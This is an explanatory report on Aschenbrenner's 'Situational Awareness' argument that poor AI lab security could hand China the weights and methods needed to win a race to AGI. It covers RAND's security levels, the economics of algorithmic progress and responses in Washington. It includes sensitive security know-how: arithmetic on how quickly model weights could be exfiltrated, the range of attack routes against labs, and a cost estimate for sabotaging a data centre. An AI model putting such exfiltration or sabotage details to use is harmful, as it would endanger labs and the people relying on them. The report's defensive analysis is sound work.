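# The argument that AI lab security will decide a US–China race to AGI

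## The 2024 essay, its author and what there is to steal

A few companies, most of them American, develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. These companies are called labs, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI and some of its rivals openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of human cognitive work at least as well as people. Since 2024, an argument has circulated widely in Silicon Valley and Washington that the United States and China are racing to AGI, that the American labs guard their work so poorly that China can steal it, and that lab security will therefore strongly affect who wins.

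The best-known statement of this argument is a chapter in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that runs to 165 pages as a PDF. He published it online in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), recommended the series as a synthesis of what people at the top of Silicon Valley were discussing, but warned that it relied on "lots of speculation and projection".

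The whole series depends on Aschenbrenner's forecast that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible", which he bases on extending past trends. He measures progress in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. The computing power behind the largest models had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and better methods had been adding about as much again. Together, the two trends gave a gain of about tenfold a year. He compared OpenAI's GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, which came four years later, to a smart high-schooler, and he expected a second jump of that size by 2027. He also counted on what he calls "unhobbling", changes that turn a chatbot into an agent able to carry out long tasks by itself.

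In the next chapter, Aschenbrenner argues that once AI systems can do AI research, hundreds of millions of them could compress a decade of progress in methods into a year or less. The result would be superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Four essays on "The Challenges" follow, covering the building of enormous data centres, security, the control of systems smarter than their makers, and the rivalry with China. In his one-line summary of the security essay, "Lock Down the Labs", he accuses the labs of handing the key secrets of AGI to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". In a later chapter, he predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The security essay depends on the earlier forecasts, since a theft could hardly settle a contest between great powers unless AGI were near and superintelligence soon to follow.

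Aschenbrenner says openly that the series is based on "publicly-available information, my own ideas, general field-knowledge, or SF-gossip" (SF is San Francisco). His account of conditions inside the labs is therefore largely one insider's testimony, and his quarrel with his former employer is relevant to how reliable it is.

### The author and his dismissal

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany and graduated from Columbia University at 19, first in his class. Sharon Goldman (2025) writes in the Fortune profile *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* that he then worked for the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until the exchange collapsed in November 2022. He joined OpenAI in 2023, on a new team looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information.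 He launched an investment fund around the time the essays came out.

Most of the detail about the dismissal comes from a single interview, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Leopold Aschenbrenner* on the day the series appeared. By Aschenbrenner's account, he wrote an internal memo in 2023 calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its models or key methods. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, most of whom called it helpful. Some weeks later, after an event he describes only as a major security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board pressed management about security, and management was angry with him. He says human resources then gave him an official warning, and someone there told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

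OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner months later. He says that a company lawyer first questioned him about his views on AGI, how much security it needed, whether the government should be involved, and his loyalty to the company. OpenAI then searched his digital records and found the alleged leak. He describes it as a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures, and says he removed a reference to a planned computing cluster before sending it to three outside researchers for comment. When he asked what in it was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought the line was harmless because OpenAI had already publicly announced a four-year planning horizon. The company also accused him of being unforthcoming during the investigation and objected to his discussing policy with outsiders. He concedes that he had "ruffled some feathers" and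 had not always been diplomatic.

Aschenbrenner and OpenAI contradict each other about why he was dismissed. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him he was being fired, rather than warned again, "because of the security memo". OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised but that they "did not lead to his separation", according to a New York Times report reprinted by The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). She added that the company disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work.

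The same report disclosed a breach that OpenAI had kept from the public. Early in 2023, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed its latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff that April but did not inform the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

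This breach may not be the incident in Aschenbrenner's story, although the newspaper connected the two, because the dates fit badly. Aschenbrenner says the incident came a few weeks after he wrote his memo as an employee. But in a longer version of the statement quoted by the news site CryptoSlate, Bourgeois said that OpenAI had dealt with the breach and told its board about it "before he joined the company". A footnote in Patel's transcript withdraws an earlier link because the linked item was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant. It is still not known which incident he did mean.

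OpenAI acknowledges that he raised security concerns, the newspaper reported that he took them to the board in a memo, and nobody disputes the date of the firing or the official reason for it. He is the only source for the warning from human resources and its wording, the lawyer's questions, the contents of the shared document and the remark tying the firing to the memo. OpenAI did not respond when the newsletter Transformer asked about his version in June 2024 for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. Even if his version is right in every detail, it shows how one company treated a critic, not how well that company could have kept out Chinese intelligence. That depends first on what a thief would want to steal.

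### Weights, secrets and copies

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers arrive at them by training, in which a computer adjusts the numbers repeatedly until the model performs well on huge amounts of data. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), the weights are the main target for theft because they contain the result of everything that went into the model, including the data, the methods and the compute (the processing power used to train or run a model).

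A developer spends far more to train a model than a thief needs to run it. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4 and one of nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Aschenbrenner told Patel that such figures cover only the rent of the machines, and put the cost of the whole GPT-4 cluster at about $500 million. Someone who has the finished weights needs only knowledge of the model's architecture, which an expert might infer from the structure of the weights, and enough compute to run the model. RAND put the cost of that compute at less than half a cent for some 750 words of text. The thief can also remove any restrictions and monitoring the developer had imposed.

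Weights are also portable. As an illustration, with round numbers that describe no particular model, take a trillion parameters stored at one byte each:

- 1 trillion parameters × 1 byte = 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits
- 8 trillion bits ÷ 100 million bits per second = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

The file would fit on a portable drive, and an ordinary office connection could send it out of the building in a day. A connection a hundred times faster would take about 13 minutes.

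The size of the weights also helps the defender, because large files are easier to watch and block than small ones, as RAND notes. If a lab limited all outgoing traffic from the machines that store the weights to one megabit a second, the terabyte in the example would take about three months to leak out. Most employees who work with a model do not need to read the raw file, so a lab can let them use it through an interface that does not permit copying. Such measures were not universal when RAND wrote. By its count, at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irretrievably. It cited a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. These measures are irrelevant to a model whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, as several companies do.

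Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building better models, or for building them with less compute. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes where such methods are used. Some improve training, for instance through a better architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Others refine a model after its main training, often at low cost, and still others make the finished model cheaper to run. A secret may be in source code, a chat thread and several researchers' heads at once, and the most valuable are sometimes short enough to pass on in a conversation at a party. The hacker who read OpenAI's staff forum in 2023 took material of this kind, which did not require access to the weights.

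Researchers measure the value of better methods in terms of effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used. A technique that halves the compute needed for a given result benefits a lab as much as doubling its chips would. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a study of language models from 2012 to 2023 in which the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That is nearly a threefold gain a year, close to the half order of magnitude that Aschenbrenner assumed. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs about three times as many chips to keep up, and learning the missing methods would save it from having to buy the extra chips.

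An adversary that steals the weights of a leading model gets a working system immediately, but only that one system. A stolen method can improve every model the adversary trains from then on, provided it has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

A developer can also use distillation to copy some of a rival model's ability without stealing its weights. It sends the stronger model many questions through the rival's public service, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. RAND included distillation in its list of attacks in 2024. Aschenbrenner's chapter focuses on weights and algorithmic secrets, and distillation fits neither category.

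### RAND's five security levels

Arguments about whether a lab is "secure" can't be settled without specifying the attacker. RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defines a security level (SL) for each. Both governments and labs have used its terms.

| Level | Attackers whom a lab at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
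| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

To build the scale, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the labs, and listed 38 ways to get a model's weights, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to armed break-ins. With the experts' help, they rated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. They then assigned each protective measure to the lowest security level whose attackers could use the method it guards against. A lab at SL3 should therefore be able to stop a criminal gang, but it would be unprepared for some of the methods a state agency could use.

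The scale is least reliable at its top levels, which matter most for a contest with China. The experts largely agreed about what amateurs and criminals can do but disagreed much more about states. RAND also suspected that its ratings understated the danger, because victims often take years to discover the most advanced operations, and many never become public. A more recent draft, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, requires that a lab at the highest level could plausibly stop attacks by institutions with the resources of a state and expertise years ahead of anything publicly known. Even the most advanced states rarely mount such operations, so whether a lab needs SL4 or SL5 against China depends on how much Beijing wants what the lab has.

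RAND's 2024 security levels cover only model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added five parallel levels for algorithmic secrets. A lab can rate high on one scale and low on the other, for example if it protects its weights well but its researchers discuss their methods over lunch.

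## The case that lab security decides the contest

Aschenbrenner wrote his security chapter as a call to action and left much of its support to other chapters. In order, and in its strongest form, the whole argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems able to do the work of an AI researcher could exist by about 2027, and within roughly a year they could produce superintelligence. (Forecast)
2. A country that leads in superintelligence by a year or two, and perhaps only by months, will have a decisive military advantage. (Forecast)
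3. The United States should plan for an all-out Chinese effort, because China can build enough computing power to compete once its leaders see what is at stake. (Strategic judgement)
4. American labs have better methods than Chinese ones (fact of 2024), and if they keep their secrets, the gap will grow until it is worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. (Forecast)
5. The labs cannot keep out even ordinary espionage by a state. (Fact of 2024, largely on Aschenbrenner's word)
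6. Unless they change, China will steal their key methods within 12 to 24 months and, later, the weights of AGI itself. (Forecast)
7. China can use what it steals fast enough to erase the American lead. (Forecast)
8. Only a lead of a year or two leaves enough time to make superintelligence safe. (Strategic judgement)
9. The labs can protect their weights and methods, but only if all of them act, start years ahead and eventually get government help. (Strategic judgement)

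Conclusion: lab security will decide whether the United States keeps its lead, so the labs and the government must start locking down at once.

Aschenbrenner's best evidence that security was poor, in the security chapter of Situational Awareness, is Google DeepMind's admission that it was at level 0 on its own published scale. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and corresponds to RAND's five levels. As Aschenbrenner reads it, a lab needs level 3 against a country like North Korea and level 4 to have even a chance against a top-priority operation by the strongest states. He thought Google probably had the best security of any lab, although US authorities had recently arrested a man for stealing AI code from it. The admission covers only how one company protects its weights. Aschenbrenner also claims that thousands of people across the labs could see the most important methods, with almost no background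 checks, but readers have only his word for this. He quotes the investor Marc Andreessen as saying that China was downloading all American AI research every night, but Andreessen called this his own assumption.

### Military advantage and China's prospects

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to explain why a short lead would matter. The American-led coalition barely matched Iraq in troops and tanks, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He expects superintelligent systems to do decades of military research in a few years, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce an advantage as large as the coalition's over Iraq.

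He also thinks the leader could probably disable an enemy's nuclear weapons. Better sensors might find submarines, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage missiles on the ground, and automated factories might turn out thousands of interceptors. The Gulf War doesn't support this part of the forecast, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner was more careful when he spoke to Patel. He was "pretty confident" about a two-year lead, which would leave time to build robots and weapons, but had "some uncertainty" about how easily the leader could gain a decisive advantage.

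Aschenbrenner thought China could compete by building more than the United States and stealing its labs' methods. By 2024 China could make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, on which many labs had trained their models. In the previous decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Aschenbrenner expected electricity, more than chips, to limit the largest data centres, although he called the number of 7-nanometre chips China could produce "a critical open question". He conceded that the Chinese government might be incompetent or stifle AI with regulation, but he did not want the United States to count on it.

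He expected Western labs to stay well ahead in methods, because they employed much of the key talent and had made all the recent breakthroughs. Theft would let China make up for its main weakness.

### When weights and methods matter

Aschenbrenner thinks a thief who took GPT-4's weights in 2024 would have gained little, because the thief could not have learned from them how to build the next model, but that the weights of an AGI would be far more valuable.

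He still wanted work on protecting weights to begin immediately. Protection against a state requires new hardware and redesigned data centres, which engineers would need to test over several rounds. If AGI was three or four years away and the defences took about as long, a lab that waited until its weights were valuable would start too late. It would have to choose between finishing a superintelligence that China could copy and pausing until the defences were ready, at the risk of losing its lead.

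He considered methods more urgent because he believed researchers were already working out the ones that would lead to AGI. The labs were approaching what he calls the data wall, the point where they run out of training text. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he notes that Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A large public archive of web pages contained only about 30 trillion after simple deduplication.

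Labs hoped to get past the wall with methods that let a model learn from its own practice. Aschenbrenner compared this to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which first imitated human players and then became superhuman by playing millions of games against itself. He thought a country without an equivalent method for language models would be stuck at the wall, even with far more chips. But he saw "a very real chance" that nobody would find one soon and that progress would stall.

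Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 that the key breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. He called the loss irreversible because a lab cannot make a rival forget a method. A Chinese company could get the secrets without hacking anyone, by offering $100 million to a researcher who knew them.

Until about 2022 the labs published most of their methods, which is one reason Chinese developers could make good models. Aschenbrenner expected the gap between American and Chinese labs to widen because the leading labs had stopped publishing. He also thought they could keep new methods secret if they tried, since only dozens of people at a lab need to know the details of any one breakthrough. Wall Street trading firms protect secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, and some keep their advantage for years.

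### What a lead in methods is worth

At Aschenbrenner's assumed rate of half an order of magnitude a year, the total gain from better methods after *n* years is 10 to the power of 0.5*n*:

- one year: 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2 times
- two years: 10^1 = 10 times
- three years: 10^1.5 ≈ 32 times
- four years: 10^2 = 100 times

A lab whose methods are two years behind would gain as much by stealing the newer methods as by buying a chip cluster ten times larger.

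He compares this with American export controls, which keep Nvidia's best chips out of China and which he supports. He estimated that they roughly tripled what Chinese labs paid for compute. A Huawei chip that cost about $17,000 performed like an A100, while Nvidia's newer H100 was about three times as good and cost $20,000 to $25,000. By those figures, a Chinese buyer got 2 to 2.6 times less computing power for the same money, which he rounds to "2-3x". One year of secrets would therefore offset the controls' whole effect on cost, and two years would offset it three times over. But the comparison covers only cost. If China could not get enough chips at any price, the controls would hurt it more than a threefold cost suggests.

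The two disadvantages multiply. Suppose an American lab spends $10 billion on chips and its methods are two years ahead of a Chinese rival's. To match it, the rival needs ten times the computing power and pays three times as much for each unit, so it has to spend $300 billion. If it steals the methods, it has to spend only $30 billion.

The assumed rate of half an order of magnitude comes from studies of published models. Aschenbrenner relied first on a study of image recognition between 2012 and 2021, and then on new work on language models by the research group Epoch AI. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, derived the estimate that RAND cites, a halving of the compute needed about every 8 months, from more than 200 test results. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 14 months. A later estimate, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*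 (2025), is higher, at about sixfold a year. Over a lead of several years, small differences in the rate become very large ones:

| Assumed rate of progress | One year | Two years | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an order of magnitude a year | 3.2× | 10× | 100× |
| Halving every 14 months | 1.8× | 3.3× | 11× |
| Halving every 8 months | 2.8× | 8× | 64× |
| Halving every 5 months | 5.3× | 28× | 776× |
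| Sixfold a year | 6× | 36× | 1,296× |

Two years of secrets are worth about as much as the chip controls at the slowest of these rates and considerably more at the others, so Aschenbrenner's comparison holds for most of the plausible range.

A deeper problem with treating efficiency as a multiplier that any lab can apply is that the gain can depend on the size of the model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed well-known improvements from small language models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold. They then compared how different designs improve with size and extrapolated to the largest models of 2023. Two changes accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct (measured in orders of magnitude): the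 switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes helped large models much more than small ones.

The estimate extrapolates a long way from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters. If it is right, progress comes mostly from a few big discoveries, and the value of a year's secrets depends on whether labs made one that year. A thief with little compute would also gain less than the full multiplier. Labs published both of the big discoveries, so the history of those discoveries doesn't show how long a rival would have needed to find them independently.

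Some of the gain also comes from better training data. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI counts better data as part of what researchers usually call algorithmic progress. A spy can pick up an idea in conversation, but would have to copy a data set or rebuild it.

Aschenbrenner's calculation also assumes that China learns only by theft during those years. If Chinese researchers found half of two years' gains themselves, measured in orders of magnitude, the secrets left to steal would be equivalent to 3.2 times as much compute instead of 10. Patel objected that inventors often reach the same idea at about the same time, and asked why China could master the engineering of huge training runs but not find the next training method. "I don't know," Aschenbrenner began, then described how wartime Germany had taken a wrong turn in its atomic research. He insisted that American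 labs had much better scientists and would have a two-year lead if they locked down.

Aschenbrenner thinks Chinese labs could use stolen methods. Skeptics argue that much of the skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and can't write it down. He agrees that this is true of the engineering behind large training runs, but he thinks Chinese labs already have that skill. In his view, the remaining methods, such as the design of the model, could be explained in an hour-long call.

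### Theft of an automated researcher

Aschenbrenner most fears a theft just as a lab finishes a model that can do AI research by itself. China would then get the methods American labs had already found and a workforce that could invent new ones.

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Leopold Aschenbrenner estimates that by 2027 a leading lab would have enough chips to run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers. They would not make progress a million times faster, because researchers must test ideas by training models, and the number of chips limits how many tests they can run. But he finds it hard to believe that so many researchers couldn't use the same chips at least ten times as effectively. At ten times the old pace, a year would bring five orders of magnitude of progress, a 100,000-fold gain.

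At that rate, efficiency would improve about 2.6 times in a month, nearly as much as it had in a full year before. A lead of a few months would become very large if only the leader had automated researchers. But if a rival stole them at the start, the lead would vanish, no matter how far behind the rival had been. China might then move faster than the United States by skipping precautions that an American lab would take.

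China would not need as many chips as the United States. While discussing data centres in the Middle East, Aschenbrenner told Patel that a country with a third of the US's compute could still run 33 million "extremely smart scientists", which might be enough to design terrible weapons. The weights would also be harder to guard at this point, because labs would want to run their automated researchers on the large clusters that normally serve customers, and every cluster that ran the model would hold a copy.

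Limited compute for experiments is the weakest point in this scenario, and Aschenbrenner calls it the most important bottleneck. He attributes the best version of the objection to his friend James Bradbury, who argues that universities have tens of thousands of AI researchers but contribute little to the most advanced models because they lack compute. If Bradbury is right, millions of stolen automated researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips, and would wait longer in China than in the United States. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics did not work on language models until recently and don't know what the labs know. A thief who took the lab's methods along with its weights would have that knowledge but would still need the chips.

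He also describes a slower scenario. Systems that automate more than 90% of research might appear in 2027 or 2028 and roughly triple the pace of progress, and the tenfold speed-up might follow a year later. In that case no single theft would be as decisive, because a copy stolen early would still need human researchers to do the rest of the work.

### Why the size of the lead matters

Aschenbrenner worries about a narrow American victory almost as much as about a defeat. Nobody knows how to control systems much smarter than people, and he thinks developers may have to slow down during the rapid progress to find out. They might delay the next model by six months or use much of their compute for safety research. A country with a two-year lead could take the six months and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall four months behind.

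In a close race, each side would fear that it might lose everything by pausing, and both would take risks they could otherwise avoid. Aschenbrenner contrasts a lead of one to two years, which he says gives "a reasonable margin to get safety right", with a lead of one to two months, which he says leaves none. He doesn't base these numbers on an estimate of how long the safety work would take. He gives reason to prefer a longer lead but doesn't show that a year would be enough.

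He sees little hope of an agreement to slow down together. The nuclear treaties of the 1980s worked, he argues, because both sides kept thousands of warheads, and a country that secretly built more would have gained little. If being a few months ahead in AI were decisive, a country that secretly broke an AI treaty could win outright. He would therefore offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States and its allies would win. China would accept limits on superintelligence in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference.

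Aschenbrenner acknowledges that a clear American lead would also be dangerous, because a country that expected to lose permanently would have a strong reason to attack its rival's data centres while it still could. In the interview with Patel, he said the United States might have to protect its own data centres by threatening nuclear retaliation, which he called "a terrible option".

A lead over China would also not improve safety if American labs used it to race each other. *The Project*, the chapter on a government AGI project, says that Western labs would have to coordinate to "spend" part of their lead on safety. A single project under government direction could do so more easily than several competing companies.

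### His answers to two objections

Some people in the industry object that strict security would slow American research and so help China. Aschenbrenner accepts that it would slow research, using 10% as an illustration. But he argues that a country is better off working at 90% of its speed and keeping the resulting advantage over its rivals than working at full speed and having everything stolen.

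His formula can be used to calculate the trade-off between speed and security. Suppose China makes no progress of its own for two years, while American labs improve their methods 10-fold at full speed, or 7.9-fold (10^0.9) at 90% of that speed. If good security slowed the labs to 90%, they would keep the whole 7.9-fold advantage, but if they had no security and China stole their methods instantly, they would have no advantage at all.

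Instant and total theft, however, is the extreme case. If stolen methods took a year to reach China and come into use, labs with no security would still be one year ahead, a lead of 3.2 times. A 10% slowdown would be worth accepting even then, but measures that halved the pace of research would leave the United States no better off. The case for security therefore depends on how much the measures slow research and how quickly secrets leak, and Aschenbrenner offers no measurement of either.

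Even if every lab agreed with this reasoning, none would have a good reason to act first. A lab that accepted a 10% slowdown would fall behind its American competitors, while the whole country would share the benefit. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which people acting in their own interest ruin something they share. One careful lab also could not secure the benefit alone, because a spy could steal the same method from another lab that knew it and did not protect it.

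A government could solve this problem by imposing the same rules on every lab. Aschenbrenner also wants it involved because he thinks no private company could withstand a Chinese intelligence service that had made AGI its top priority. State hackers had broken into Microsoft repeatedly. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably still steal the weights after an all-out private effort, and that only something like a government project could bring the probability of theft below 10%. This is one person's guess, and readers cannot check who made it or how. Aschenbrenner considers security alone a sufficient reason for such a project, which could impose military-style measures such as vetting and isolated data centres.

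He didn't demand all of this at once. He thought China had not yet grasped the importance of AGI in 2024, so the labs only needed to stay ahead of its actual espionage efforts. Good commercial security might be enough at first, with help from the US government as the espionage grew. He expected the government to demand a security crackdown sooner or later, and argued that a sudden one would slow research much more than gradual preparation.

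Others say that the United States would win even if its secrets leaked, because it would move faster in other ways. Aschenbrenner replies that China might build larger data centres and be less cautious, so it could win with equally good models. Even if the United States won by a month or two, he argues, it would still have been in the dangerous race he wants to avoid. Hackers from Russia, Iran and North Korea could also steal the models, and a small lead over China would be no comfort if all these countries had a copy of a superintelligence.

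### What the conclusion depends on

Several of Aschenbrenner's more striking claims could be wrong without much damage to the argument. AGI could arrive later than 2027, as long as it arrived before labs that started late could build strong defences. A lead in methods could be worth less than 100 times the compute, and the leader could be unable to disable nuclear weapons, as long as superintelligence would still transform the balance of power. The safety argument gives people who care little about American dominance a separate reason to want the labs secure.

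The conclusion holds only if AGI leads quickly to something much stronger. If AI improved gradually for decades, the United States would lose money and some of its advantage to a theft, but it would have time to recover, as it has after other thefts of technology. The labs must also be able to protect themselves at a bearable cost. If no defence could stop China, spending more on security would slow American research without preventing theft.

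The premises about China must all be true at once, but they are in tension. China must be able to use what it steals, with enough chips, electricity and engineers to run a stolen model or train its own with stolen methods, yet still need to steal it. If Chinese researchers could find the same methods within a few months, securing the labs would gain the United States only those months.

Aschenbrenner's forecast that China might build more data centres than the United States also limits how much security can decide. On his premises, poor security could lose the United States the race, but even a perfectly protected American lab could lose to a rival with several times its computing power. He told Patel that a clear American lead would require both secure labs and a 100-gigawatt cluster in the United States, which would use more than a fifth of the country's electricity production.

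## What Washington took from the argument

Aschenbrenner wrote for people in power. Goldman compares his aim to that of George Kennan, the American diplomat whose "Long Telegram" of 1946 warned Washington about the Soviet Union. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to help win the race to AGI and to impose strict security on the labs. Officials could do the first without the second, so a government that joins the race hasn't necessarily accepted his argument about lab security.

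### Readers and endorsements

Ivanka Trump was the most famous person to endorse the series, which she praised on social media in September 2024. She had advised her father in his first term, but she held no office at the time and he was still a candidate. Her post shows that the essays had reached someone close to a future president, but not what he or his staff thought of them.

Goldman writes that policymakers and national security officials passed the series around, and that by October 2025 Aschenbrenner was talking privately with policymakers. She names none of these officials, and several of her sources spoke anonymously. Her account is plausible, but it doesn't show which agencies the essays reached or whether they changed any decisions there.

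The readers she does name are researchers and investors. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, told her he had sensed that "some general or national security person" would read the series and conclude that it required action, but he was guessing. Aschenbrenner's standing with investors is much better documented. His fund's backers include Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and by October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. It buys shares in companies likely to gain from AI, such as chipmakers and power producers, so he stands to profit if others come to share his forecast.

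Even an official who repeated the whole argument might not have got it from Aschenbrenner. An expert on AI governance told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had taken what was "already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it well. Others were bringing similar ideas to Washington before he published.

### The Commission's Manhattan Project

The closest match to the series in an official document came five months after it, in November 2024. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress on relations with China, asked lawmakers to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The proposal comes first in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the commission's annual report. The commissioners defined AGI broadly enough to include superintelligence, since their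 AGI would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task".

The Commission proposed that Congress let the executive branch sign broad, multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and provide the money for them. It also proposed that Congress direct the secretary of defense to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in a system that lets the government move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. A company building a data centre for the project could then get scarce parts ahead of other customers. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that the Commission gave no specific investment strategy.

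Neither step would make a lab harder to steal from. None of the 32 entries in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) concerns the security of AI labs. The closest is the fifth, a ban on giving China-based investors board seats or special access to information at companies in strategic technologies. The commissioners hoped it would reduce corporate espionage, but it would do nothing about hackers or bribed employees.

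Aschenbrenner considered security a sufficient reason for a government project, but the Commission proposed the project without security measures. If he is right that the labs are poorly secured, the Commission's plan could help China, because public money would pay for faster research that Chinese spies could copy.

The chapter also contains little evidence that China was racing to AGI, as critics soon pointed out. Its discussion of the AI contest mentions AGI only in the recommendation. The commissioners concluded that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power, cloud services and AI models. They cited a think tank's estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. They also quoted Joe Tsai, chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, who said in April 2024 that Chinese AI developers trailed American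 ones by at least two years.

Other figures in the chapter do show China catching up. By one estimate, the Chinese state had put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014. China's share of the world's most elite AI researchers rose from less than 3% in 2019 to 12% in 2022, while the American share fell from 65% to 57%. Some analysts thought that by June 2024 the best Chinese models matched GPT-4 on certain measures. These figures suggest that China was working hard on AI in general. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, went further than the chapter when he told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

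The commissioners did worry about American technology leaking to China, but mostly by routes that require no break-in. Chinese companies rented restricted chips through cloud services. iFlytek, a voice-recognition company that the US blacklisted in 2019, used Nvidia's A100 chips this way. Chinese developers also built systems on American models whose weights anyone could download. Better security at OpenAI or Anthropic would not have stopped either practice.

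The timing and the Manhattan Project comparison suggest that the commissioners may have got the idea from Aschenbrenner, but nobody has documented a link. They don't cite him in their discussion of chips, computing power and models or in its notes. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who put the proposal to his colleagues, explained his reasons in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He thought everyone was heading for AGI, and that the United States should assume China might surprise it at any time rather than wait for a warning from its intelligence agencies. In the published excerpt, he mentions neither Aschenbrenner's essay nor lab security. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese.

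The Commission was also interested in the subject before the essays appeared. Its chapter draws on a February 2024 hearing, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), at which Helberg gave an opening statement. The essays may have encouraged the commissioners to name AGI as a goal, but the commissioners had already decided that competition with China in AI was a matter of national security.

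A year later, in November 2025, the Commission's main technology proposal was instead a national initiative on quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). The Commission called this recommendation "Quantum First" and reprinted it as an appendix to its paper *Vying for Quantum Supremacy* (2025).

### Gladstone AI's case for a secure project

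Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, took up the half of the argument that the Commission had left out. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes their year-long investigation, in which they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals, former special forces soldiers, data centre builders and constitutional lawyers. They conclude that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American labs, and that other countries probably have too.

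Their conclusion from this is more radical than Aschenbrenner's. He feared that the United States would lose its lead, whereas they write that until the labs are secure "there is no lead for us to lose". Chinese agencies can spy on American companies, while American intelligence agencies are not allowed to. Beijing may therefore know more about OpenAI's latest work than Washington does, and may be able to use an American discovery before American agencies can.

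Harris and Harris add sabotage to the argument. National security professionals described to them a scenario in which China notices that a US lab is close to superintelligence, copies what it needs, quietly sabotages the lab's further work and gives the stolen technology to its own best companies to finish. Sabotage would reduce the skill China needs to win, because its companies would only have to outpace a lab that had been slowed down. This partly answers the objection that China would be slow to use what it stole.

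To find out how hard sabotage would be, the brothers visited a large AI data centre in November 2024 with former special forces soldiers and intelligence professionals. One of the soldiers estimated that an attacker with the right parts could destroy a key component for less than $20,000. The data centre's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. Harris and Harris put the value of the facility at $2 billion and the cost of an attack at $20,000 to $30,000. At the request of the people who had described the method and the component, they removed both from the published text, so outsiders can't check the estimate. They say that the cheapest versions of the attack would be easy to block.

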